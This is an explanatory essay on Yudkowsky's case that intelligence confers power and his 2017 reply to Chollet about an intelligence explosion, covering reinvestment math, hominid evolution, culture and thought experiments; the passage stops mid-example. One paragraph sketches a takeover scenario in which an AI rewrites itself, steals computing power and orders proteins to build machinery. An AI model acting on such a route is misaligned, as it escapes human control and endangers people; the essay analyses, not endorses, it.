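# Yudkowsky's case that intelligence confers overwhelming power, and his reply to Chollet

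## The claim and Chollet's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of machines smarter than people. François Chollet is a French software engineer who created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks, and worked at Google from 2015 to 2024. In 2017 the two disagreed in public about the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine able to design better machines would start a runaway rise in intelligence. Yudkowsky takes the idea seriously and expects a mind much more intelligent than ours to have the kind of advantage over us that we have over chimpanzees. Chollet thinks both ideas rest on a misunderstanding of intelligence.

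Yudkowsky's case rests on his older, simpler claim that intelligence gave humans their power over every other species. Power here means the ability to change the world to suit one's goals.

### The soft species

Yudkowsky made the case in a short 2007 essay for MIRI, *The Power of Intelligence*. He starts five million years ago, with predators and prey in an arms race of teeth, claws, shells, horns and venom. Each species kept to its niche, and nobody watching would have expected an outright winner. Then an animal appeared with no armour, claws or venom, which Yudkowsky calls the Squishy Things.

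An observer judging our ancestors by their bodies would have dismissed them. Their fingers could not break a tree, and no animal's body produces the steel needed to cut stone or gets hot enough to melt metal. The idea of them editing DNA, which is far smaller than a finger, would have seemed absurd. Their descendants now do all of these things and have walked on the Moon. The observer's mistake was to consider only the tools already on the savanna, and not the more important ones these animals had yet to invent. Yudkowsky thinks people repeat this mistake when they say that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet until somebody built it a robot body.

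Yudkowsky answers two common retorts by pointing out that guns and money are themselves products of intelligence. People say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he writes, "as if guns had grown on trees". They also ask where an AI would get money, which he compares to supposing that the first humans found banknotes in the forest. Humans invented money, he argues, and it works for them and not for wasps because humans keep believing in it.

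This answer is good for humanity as a whole but weaker for a single person. A clever person usually loses to an armed one, and nobody invented firearms or currency alone. Yudkowsky moves quickly from what humanity did over many millennia to a power that sits "a few centimeters behind their own eyes", and much of Chollet's objection is to that step.

Yudkowsky thinks part of the trouble is the word "intelligence", which makes many people picture a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or a professor who would not survive outside a university. He wants them to picture an ordinary human being compared with other animals. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defines intelligence more exactly as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimization means steering the future towards outcomes that rank high on some scale of preference. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the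 chess champion Garry Kasparov, could steer only a chessboard, so it was not cross-domain. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. Natural selection also works across many domains, but it is far slower than an engineer and so less efficient.

### Three claims, and a number called k

The story of the Squishy Things is about the past. To get from there to a forecast about machines, Yudkowsky needs more, and it helps to keep the pieces apart:

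1. Intelligence was the source of human power.
2. Large gains remain above the human level.
3. Improvement in intelligence can feed on itself.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Humans might owe all their power to their brains and still be close to the upper limit of intelligence. Or machines might become far more intelligent than humans but improve only as fast as the industry that builds them.

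MIRI's *The Problem*, a general statement of the institute's position, argues from hardware and anatomy that minds can exceed the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. The human birth canal can widen only so far before walking suffers, which limited the growth of the brain, whereas engineers can sometimes give a machine ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. Facts like these make a strong case that faster and larger minds are physically possible, but they don't establish how much more such minds would get done.

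The idea that improvement feeds on itself comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so the machine could design better machines, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement a mind gets by using its present ability to improve itself. He calls this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and begins with the example of a pile of uranium to show why the size of these returns matters so much.

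On 2 December 1942, in a rackets court at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team started the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces through the fissions it causes. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks, so the team held the reaction down with cadmium-covered rods, which absorb neutrons. They then drew one rod out six inches at a time. At each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, because k had gone up but was still below 1. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the count doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

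Self-improvement can be modeled the same way, with units of improvement in place of neutrons. If a mind improves itself by one unit, and each unit produces k more in the next round, the total is 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − k) when k is below 1. At k = 0.9, the total approaches 10 units, including the original, and the fiftieth round adds about 0.005 of a unit. At k = 1.1, the fiftieth round adds about 117 units, and each later round adds more. At k = 1, every round adds one unit, so the total grows linearly.

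The speed of the process also depends on how long each round takes. In Fermi's pile, 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Without them k was 0.9946, so the reaction could grow no faster than these delayed neutrons allowed. Yudkowsky writes that if the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given a k of 1.0006 on their own, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Doubling takes about 1,155 rounds at that k in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the length of a round. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), makes this "generation time" central to the mathematics of AI that helps to build AI. He shows that growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. He also identifies a class of growth that is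 faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. If every round of improvement had to wait for a new chip factory, the explosion could be slow even with k comfortably above 1.

Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy from the pile, since uranium is not intelligent. An agent seeking returns would look for ways around an obstacle, while the pile's bricks do not push the cadmium rod back out. Fermi also understood neutrons well enough to calculate what would happen, and Yudkowsky concedes that nobody understands minds that well. He offers three scenarios to show how much depends on the unknown number.

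In the "intelligence fizzle" scenario, k is below 1. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that puts work *w* into improving itself gains only about the logarithm of *w*, and the gains soon dwindle. Engineers in this scenario can build a machine as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve little more than one, and employing people remains cheaper.

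In the "intelligence combustion" scenario, k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for many decades, as clever people reinvested the proceeds of their discoveries, and a single AI would add little to the work of more than seven billion humans. Growth therefore speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the mental labour. Yudkowsky attributes this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted an economy with a doubling time of between a month and a year. Such growth would be turbulent, but people would have some time to react.

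In the "intelligence explosion" k is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky argues from human evolution that gains in thinking do not seem to become exponentially harder, since going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Humans were also never able to use the gains from farming or science to give themselves bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could rewrite its own software, or buy or steal more computing power, without waiting for anyone to build a factory. By the time those easy gains ran out, he supposes, it could design proteins, order them from online laboratories and use them to make its own machinery.

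Yudkowsky defends this scenario, though he presents the underlying question as an open problem. The three scenarios rest on different kinds of evidence (the theory of search, the record of economic growth, and the fossil history of the brain), which is one reason people in this debate so often fail to address each other's arguments.

### Chollet's essay and the scope of the reply

Chollet published his essay on Medium in 2017. It circulates under two titles, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", and the difference is worth noticing, since one good counterexample sinks an impossibility while an implausibility can survive several. Yudkowsky used the stronger title when he answered that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), where he quotes the essay passage by passage. Chollet has five main arguments:

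- There is no such thing as general intelligence, because every mind is specialised for its own body, surroundings and problems; he cites the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems.
- People with very high IQs do not gain extraordinary power over the world, as they should if the brain were what set the limit.
- Civilisation, with its books, tools and billions of people, is the real problem solver, and a single brain is only one module in it.
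- When one part of a system improves itself, other parts become bottlenecks and hold the whole back.
- Science already improves itself in this way, and yet its progress is linear.

Chollet expects civilisation "as a whole" to create superhuman AI, but he thinks the machine could then build something greater than itself "no more than any of us can". So he grants much of the claim that there is room above the human level, and disputes the other two: that power comes from intelligence in the brain, and that improvement feeds on itself. In the terms of the 2013 paper, he puts k below 1 for a lone machine and at about 1 for civilisation, since a k of exactly 1 produces steady linear progress.

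Yudkowsky says at the outset that he will judge whether Chollet's arguments are valid, not make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. He writes that a bad argument against an explosion is still bad even if an explosion is impossible. Readers can easily forget this limit because he has the last word on every passage he quotes. He usually asks why Chollet's argument would not also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. If this reply works every time, Chollet's case fails, but k is still as unknown as it was in 2013.

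He also broadens the question a little. In 1998 he had coined the term "seed AI" for a machine that starts the loop by redesigning itself. By 2017 he preferred the term "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows with more resources and better design, whoever does the designing. Programs that play the board game Go had just improved very fast without redesigning themselves. The broader question is probably the better one, but it makes his position harder to refute, because an argument that self-improving loops always stall doesn't rule out a steep rise brought about by human engineers.

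### Where the two stand now

Yudkowsky restated the case with his colleague Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. According to its online *Resources for Chapter 1*, the opening chapter is titled "Humanity's Special Power", so the argument of 2007 still comes first. They use new examples under the heading *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, where they point out that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale goes miles down, and that humans have beaten both in metal vehicles. They now divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* they explain that everyone's predictions are tested against the same reality, so good predictors converge, while two equally skilled minds may steer towards quite different ends. They say that generality comes in degrees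 and admit that no mature formal theory of it exists.

Chollet has moved closer to Yudkowsky and Soares on definitions than the 2017 exchange would suggest. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He argued that high skill at one task proves little, because a developer with unlimited training data can "buy" it. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise advise readers to judge generality by how much a thing learns, not how much it knows. To measure learning, Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a test in which the solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Reasoning models have since come close to the top score on the original version, as *PotARCin* (2026) records, and two harder versions have followed.

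In 2025 Chollet shortened his estimate of the time left until artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human breadth, but he does not expect size alone to produce it. In the abstract of a talk that year, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expects systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions on their own, much as programmers do. In an older interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he repeated the essay's argument about self-improvement, that when one part of a system speeds up, another part starts to hold it back. He also gave little weight to the rising number of scientific papers, which in his view measures the resources that science consumes.

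## Evidence from human evolution

Chollet applies his point about bottlenecks to the brain. A brain with smarter parts, he writes, "will have more trouble coordinating them", so improving the parts should help less and less. In his reply on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky refers readers to the discussion in his 2013 paper of human evolution, the only known case of one species becoming far more intelligent than all the others. He argues that if gains in thinking had become steeply harder to get as our ancestors evolved, their brains would have shrunk and we would have close rivals in intelligence.

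### Why the brain grew

An animal has limited energy, and natural selection tends to divide it so that the last unit each organ uses adds the same number of surviving offspring. If an extra unit did more good in the immune system than in the brain, animals that moved energy from the brain to the immune system would leave more descendants. The species would shift that way until the two benefits were equal again.

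The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets it do the same work on 19 per cent. The effect on brain size would depend on how useful more thinking was. If our ancestors could already outwit a deer and extra cleverness caught no more deer, better neural wiring would have left them with smaller brains, just as a household that already has all the light it wants spends less on lighting when it buys efficient bulbs.

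The brain might also have stayed small because one part of it scaled badly. Yudkowsky illustrates this with meals of one hot dog and one bun. Every bun takes one unit of work, as does the first hot dog, but each further hot dog takes one unit more than the last. Nine meals take 54 units. Even if the buns took no work, ten hot dogs would take 55, so the saving isn't enough for a tenth meal. This is a simple example of Chollet's bottleneck, and a brain built like that would have gained little from the energy it saved.

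Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that extra brain tissue was still producing more thinking, which was still producing more offspring. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting gets cheaper, for example, people sometimes buy so much more of it that they spend more in total. The inference isn't certain, since meat and cooking may have given our ancestors more energy to use. But selection would hardly have favored using that energy on larger brains if they brought no benefit.

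Yudkowsky's figure for the growth in brain size is a little high. He puts the human brain at about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, while Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, put it at roughly three times that of the great apes. The lower figure doesn't weaken his argument, which depends only on the direction of the change. He also uses the growth as evidence against the view that each equal step in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, because five million years of improvement did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. A threefold increase slightly strengthens that point.

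Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between *Australopithecus* and us was probably in the brain's wiring. He reasons that selection can change an organ's size quickly, so if a bigger brain had been enough, our evolution would have taken much less time. He acknowledges that because size and wiring changed together, nobody can infer from this history what a further doubling of either would bring.

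Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and some people with unusually large heads were born without killing their mothers. Yudkowsky infers that recent selection for bigger brains has been weak and that the returns to brain size may have levelled off. This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's later claim that the birth canal limited brain size. Returns could have levelled off because extra brain tissue added less to thinking ability, or because better thinking added less to the number of offspring (he notes that John von Neumann had one child). Only the first explanation would matter for a machine, and fossils can't distinguish between the two.

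### The arithmetic of selection

Yudkowsky also argues that if each improvement in intelligence had been much harder to evolve than the last, humans should have competitors. For example, if full grammar had been far harder to evolve than the ability to string a few words together, chimpanzees should have gained that simpler ability while our ancestors were still evolving grammar. Instead, one species came to dominate by thinking, whereas no single species dominates the poison niche even though millions are poisonous.

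Yudkowsky uses two standard formulas from population genetics to answer a possible objection, that selection was much stronger on hominid brains than on chimpanzee brains and this hid the falling returns. Suppose the carriers of a new mutation have on average 1 + *s* offspring for every one that others have. The mutation begins in a single individual, so bad luck will usually wipe it out. Its chance of spreading to the whole population is about 2*s*. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm.

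His example is a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000. It has a 6 per cent chance of spreading through the whole population, so about 94 of every 100 such mutations disappear. Those that spread take about 875 generations (twice the natural logarithm of 500,000, divided by 0.03), or roughly 22,000 years at 25 years per generation.

If the advantage were a hundred times smaller, the chance of success would fall to 0.06 per cent, so the mutation would have to arise about 1,700 times before one copy was likely to take hold. That copy would need 87,500 generations, or some 2.2 million years, to spread through the population, which is longer than the 1.8 million years Yudkowsky allows between *Homo erectus* and ourselves. Mutations with such tiny advantages would hardly have spread at all, so each of the later improvements to the brain must have given its owners a fair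 advantage, however strong the overall selection pressure was.

This is a good argument against a steep fall in benefits, but it has two weak points. First, *s* measures reproductive advantage, which can differ from mental advantage. Yudkowsky concedes that if everyone wanted to mate with whoever seemed cleverest, a trivial mental advantage could have brought a large reproductive one, and a machine trying to improve itself gets no such benefit. Second, the formulas follow one new mutation at a time. A trait can also change when many variants that are already common, each with a slight effect, shift a little in frequency together, and the 875-generation figure doesn't account for that.

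The step from ape to human might also have been extremely improbable and still look easy to us, because nobody is around to notice the planets where intelligence never evolved. Yudkowsky answers this objection with an analogy to lockpicking, drawing on work by Robin Hanson, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Suppose many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, some of which take ten hours on average and others a hundred. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the ten-hour locks as on the hundred-hour ones, with the successes spread across the five hours. Very hard steps in the history of life should likewise be spread widely across it. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to us are so short that they are unlikely to contain such a step, though the origin of life or of many-celled animals could be one.

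Yudkowsky expects engineers to have an easier time than natural selection, which almost never produces a freely rotating wheel because half a wheel is useless to an animal. He would be astonished if they took eighty years to build a mind like *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since apes and humans share most of the brain's architecture and he calls the rest icing on the cake. But he allows that engineers might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks by a completely different route, in which case we could infer nothing from the spacing of the hominid stages. Engineers took such a route with language models, which learn from text that people wrote, so the order and timing of hominid stages are a poor guide to the models' development.

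### Language and culture as a one-time gain

The most serious objection to the argument is that human brains did improve, but the improvement doesn't explain the Moon landing. There are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans can talk. They pass on what they learn, so knowledge and tools build up over generations, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. Yudkowsky himself compares dividing the credit to working out which investments produced a portfolio's return. If the total return was 20 per cent, the more of it came from shares, the less came from bonds. In the same way, any credit that goes to writing can't also go to the brain. And if learning to accumulate knowledge was a threshold, crossing it was a one-time gain that a smarter machine can't be expected to repeat.

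Herrmann's team tested a version of this idea by giving the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks covered the physical world (tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities, choosing a tool) and six covered dealing with others. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have led by a similar margin on both kinds of task.

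| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical problems and did much better on social ones, especially learning by watching. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning what their group knows, and that most of our other abilities develop from these skills.

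They also point out that the children did better at using a noise or a bulge to work out where a reward was, so the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. That ability would be more general than social learning and closer to what Yudkowsky means by intelligence. The social results are also open to dispute, because humans designed and ran the tests. The Los Angeles Times' *'Cultural intelligence' gives toddlers advantage over chimps* mentions another study in the same issue of *Science*, in which apes and monkeys were good at reading others' intentions.

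The subjects' ages matter more for this debate. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains had years left to grow. An adult human easily beats a chimpanzee at physical reasoning, and the experiment can't show how much of that later lead comes from schooling and how much from the human brain itself.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives culture most of the credit. *The cultural evolution of technology*, which he wrote with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, describes the Central Inuit of the Arctic, who lived in small groups through winters averaging about −25°C. They needed caribou-skin clothing, so they had to know how to cure hides, make needles and thread, and cut and stitch the pieces. They also needed snow houses that stayed at about 10°C inside and, with no wood to burn, soapstone lamps fuelled by seal fat. The Inuit inherited this knowledge, which a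 clever stranger would not work out before the first storm. Chollet could use the example unchanged, because the know-how that keeps people alive there belongs to the group and its history.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different reason for discounting the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Richard Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes it at length from Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Christiano argues that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. When circumstances changed and selection began to favour these skills, progress looked like a leap. AI developers, by contrast, always select for usefulness, so he expects it to rise more smoothly. In the comments on Ngo's post, Rohin Shah compares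 this to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra and learns it very quickly. Anyone measuring only the student's algebra would see a sudden jump, even though the student had been learning steadily.

Ngo isn't convinced that selection merely overlooked culture. He asks why, if a little culture would have helped other animals, none of them has even a primitive language, including parrots, which can form words. One possible answer is that culture is useful only once copying is accurate. A skill that each learner copies correctly 90 per cent of the time survives about ten handovers on average, and at 95 per cent it survives about twenty, so a modest improvement in memory or attention could suddenly make culture worthwhile. Ngo's very rough guesses are 45 per cent that selection overlooked culture, 40 per cent that it wasn't much use to animals without our other skills, and 15 per cent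 that it was too complex for them.

Christiano's argument is about how abrupt the rise was and does not dispute the size of the gap. Even on his account, fairly simple changes to an ape were enough to start the process that led to nuclear physics.

Work on other apes also makes it harder to separate brains from culture. *Insights into human evolution from 60 years of research on chimpanzees* (2021) reviews findings from Gombe in Tanzania, where chimpanzees make tools, hunt in groups and share the meat. In zoos, Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, solve problems better than the more solitary orangutans of Borneo. If animals with more chances to learn from each other also evolve greater individual intelligence, then culture and individual intelligence probably rose together in our ancestors too.

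Yudkowsky's answer starts from that joint dependence. He supposes that chimpanzees able to transfer skills directly from brain to brain would still not understand linear algebra in a million years. He accepts that there is a threshold and asks how far past it we are. Humans pass on knowledge slowly, through speech, and every child starts again from nothing. Machines could copy a complete skill, or make a thousand Einsteins who share their thoughts. We might be only 1 per cent of the way over the threshold, with nearly all of the benefit still to come.

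He also raises the obvious objection that the first 1 per cent of sharing might bring most of the benefit. A thousand people who share a little could outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but a thousand who share perfectly might still lose to a hundred million who share a little. In reply, he asks why the printing press, which only improved sharing, led to gains that seem larger than those from speech or writing. This is suggestive, but printing arrived alongside many other changes, and its effects are no easier to isolate than the brain's.

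Yudkowsky treats generality in the same way, arguing that being able to compute anything in principle is different from having a mind suited to it. In *Schild's Ladder*, the novelist Greg Egan imagined a theorem that any mind at the human level can think anything thinkable, so no higher level exists. Yudkowsky replies that a person who can't grasp linear algebra could, given endless time and paper, simulate von Neumann's brain by hand and still not grasp linear algebra.

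Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed real thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that no big ones remain. The ones he can already see include rewriting one's own code, spreading onto new hardware, and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error. These are real differences between people and machines, and the last two already exist in ordinary computing. We can only guess whether crossing them would bring anything on the scale of language. Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to confirm or refute a claimed one-time gain from growth records, and the same difficulty applies to his claim that more such gains are coming.

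### What exceptional people show

Chollet tests the claim that intelligence confers power more directly by pointing to people with very high IQs, who in his view neither take over the world nor solve problems thought unsolvable. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he adds that no human brain on its own has ever designed an intelligence greater than itself, and that over billions of lives one would have done so if it were possible. He argues that circumstances limit what intelligence can achieve. In his examples, a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had a language of perhaps 5,000 words and nothing to read, and an AI with a superhuman brain, put in a human body today, would likely do no better than a smart person.

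Yudkowsky first quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose whole response was "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky himself replies that even these people had ordinary human brains. None had a brain a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than normal, and none could have had a large piece of mental machinery that other people lack.

Because sexual reproduction shuffles genes, a complex ability works reliably only once almost everyone has it. Suppose a new ability needs ten genes, and half the population carries each of them. The chance that one person has all ten is one half to the tenth power, or 1 in 1,024, so the full set appears too rarely to help its parts spread. Complex machinery therefore has to build up in sequence. One gene becomes nearly universal because it is already useful, and then a second, useful only alongside the first, can spread. If 99 per cent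 of people carry each of the ten genes, about nine in ten have the full set.

Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine and different ornaments. The fastest of these cars doesn't show how fast a vehicle can go. His usual comparison with chimpanzees makes a similar point. The cleverest chimpanzee never built a rocket, yet humans reached the Moon. He adds that no human could have reinvented Go strategy alone and beaten the masters, as the program AlphaGo Zero did in three days.

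The genetic argument rules out people with new faculties, but it allows small adjustments to have large effects. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky observes that von Neumann did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person, with a brain that was apparently less than twice the average size. Exceptional people are therefore poor evidence for Chollet's case when judged by scientific output. His case is stronger for power in the ordinary sense, because von Neumann did not run a country or an economy.

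Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist, discussed the essay on his blog in December 2017 and agreed with Chollet on this point. He wrote that some individuals have changed the course of history, but typically not through intelligence alone. He cited the sad life of William James Sidis, a child prodigy who entered Harvard at eleven and spent his adult years in obscurity. Barak expected a program to reach an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, soon, but thought this would have few consequences. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes the related point that an excellent score on an IQ test doesn't establish broad ability outside the test.

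Barak disagreed with Chollet about science. He argued that scientific progress has been speeding up because scientists use its results as tools for making more. He also thought that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large enough and ran fast enough. This route to great power is more modest than one that relies on a lone supergenius, and the fate of Sidis is irrelevant to it.

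Yudkowsky's reply blocks Chollet's inference. Human intelligence varies over a narrow range, and the top of that range doesn't limit minds built differently. But differences among people also can't show that power keeps increasing with intelligence beyond that range, and within it the two seem only loosely linked. For evidence of a larger effect, Yudkowsky has to turn to the gap between humans and chimpanzees, where brains and culture changed together.

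Power could also level off for reasons outside the mind. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who observes that uncertainty builds up quickly in any forecast, until "further computational power doesn't help you". A mind well above ours would reach that limit too, perhaps much further out than we do, but we can't tell from the human record how much further.

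## Theory and thought experiment: how far thinking goes with little data

People are too alike for their history to show what a far better mind could do, so Yudkowsky also argues from theory. He thinks that scientists deduce almost none of what they could from their observations, and that a superintelligence could therefore learn much more from the same data before it had to wait for more. He wrote a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008), to illustrate this.

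### A message from the stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 by our standards and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one each second, becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. These changes form a string of bits. They stop after a month and a half, when the string is 4,194,304 bits long.

Analysts look for repetition. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places, and the pattern roughly repeats after 16,384 bits. Since 16,384 is 512 × 32, the message looks like a grid of 256 rows, with 512 cells in each row and 32 bits in each cell. After years of work, two theories survive. The grid is either a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space or an encoding of a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change by fixed rules. To check that a theory does more than fit the data already seen,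 the analysts show bright students only the first 32 rows and test how well the students' models predict the other 224.

A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements of the five-dimensional objects and look nothing like what the leading automaton theories predicted. The third grid requires a major change in the equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected. The five grids hold about 2.6 megabytes, roughly the size of a phone photograph, and from them people have worked out much of the physics of another universe. The senders then turn out to be the slow and less able side, and humanity is to them what a superintelligence would be to us.

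Yudkowsky invented the universe in the thought experiment, so the analysts' success proves nothing by itself. One early reader also objected that the analysts could read the message only because they had grown up in a world rich in other data. This objection matters less for a machine trained on human writing, which starts with our mathematics and physics, but it matters a great deal for a machine that has seen only a few pictures.

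Yudkowsky agrees with the people who sometimes tell him that there is a theoretical limit to what anyone can deduce from finite data. One more bit can be expected to remove at most half of the remaining probability. With a million equally likely hypotheses, a question that splits them evenly leaves 500,000, the next leaves 250,000, and 20 such questions leave about one, because 2 to the 20th power is 1,048,576. The questions have to be well chosen, because one like "Is it number 417?" will almost always get the answer no, which removes only one of the million hypotheses. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it is uncorrelated with.

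Solomonoff induction, the ideal here, makes predictions by considering every hypothesis a computer program could express and giving simpler ones more weight. It would need infinite computing power, so nobody can build it. Yudkowsky complains that when people hear there is a limit, they assume it must be near the performance they are used to. He points out that a supernova's heat is also limited, yet a flame-retardant suit is no protection against it.

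### Three frames of an apple

Yudkowsky concludes from the story that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity (Einstein's theory of gravity as curved space and time) as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame.

Suppose the camera takes 30 frames a second and someone lets go of the apple at the first frame. The apple falls 5.4 millimetres by the second frame and another 16.3 by the third. The difference between those distances, 10.9 millimetres, gives a single value for the acceleration, and three positions can give no more than that. Near the Earth, the predictions of relativity and Newton's theory differ by roughly one part in a billion. Over this drop, that is about 0.02 nanometres, less than the width of an atom.

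Evidence shifts the odds between two theories only if one of them predicted it better. Newton's and Einstein's theories predict the same three frames of the falling apple, so the frames don't change the odds between them. If the machine is considering relativity by the third frame, that is because it had already explored the mathematics of curved space. Yudkowsky doesn't really claim more than this. He allows that Newton's theory might be the favourite, and he notes that Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry before Einstein needed it. The claim is defensible on this reading, but the frames contribute very little to it.

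The computational physicist titotal, who posts on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, took the claim in a stronger sense. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) argues that the frames would not lead even to Newton's theory of gravity. A machine would learn a great deal from the first few images. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, marks near its centre move further than marks near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. After that, new frames quickly become less informative, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

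Newton's law holds that all masses attract each other, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move closer together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the pull between them is under three trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the machine would have to imagine an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A simpler explanation would be that the ground pulls on everything with a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

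Henry Cavendish needed heavy balls, a delicate balance and a draught-proof enclosure to measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory. The evidence for Einstein over Newton came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit drifts 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. At the end of the post, titotal admits that its pictures of an apple and of grass are computer graphics, made without using either theory of gravity.

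The spaceship is an awkward example for titotal's side, because Einstein started from the thought that someone in a closed box can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that considered the spaceship would already be partway to relativity.

Readers who replied argued mostly about simplicity. One thought that Einstein's equations are short for anyone familiar with curved space, and that Solomonoff induction counts the length of a law but ignores the time needed to compute its results. The physicist answered that relativity seemed natural to Einstein because he knew how light and electromagnetism behave, which three frames don't show. The reader then declined to defend the three-frame claim. Another reader pointed out that a complete hypothesis must also describe the camera, the planet and the apple, which takes far more space than either law of gravity. A machine looking for the shortest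 total description might therefore settle on the wrong physics.

Historians have a similar argument about Newton, who said that a falling apple gave him the idea of universal gravity in 1666. Prominent biographers believed him, but leading scholars of his *Principia* didn't. *How a falling apple could have helped Newton discover universal gravity* (2024) tries to settle the matter with a thought experiment from one of Newton's manuscripts. *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611* (Gorelik, 2023) describes a route to the law that needed only Galileo's knowledge and skills. If that is right, the law was within reach some 76 years before Newton published it, and Yudkowsky has a real example of people leaving evidence unused. But Galileo had done experiments and owned a telescope, and Newton could compare the apple with the Moon. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's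 centre as the apple, and its acceleration towards the Earth is 3,600 times smaller. Comparing the two shows how gravity weakens with distance, which nobody could learn from the apple alone.

### Decoding by experiment

In 2022 a LessWrong member tested the story's premise by posting a binary file, supposedly from a friend at NASA, and giving readers two weeks to work out what process had generated it. The file held 2,095 numbers. The program that generated them started with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5 and worked along the list, appending new numbers to the end. When the next two numbers, *x* and *y*, were both between −2 and 2, it appended *xy* + 1, *x* − *y* and *y* − *x*. Otherwise it took only *x* and appended *x*/2.

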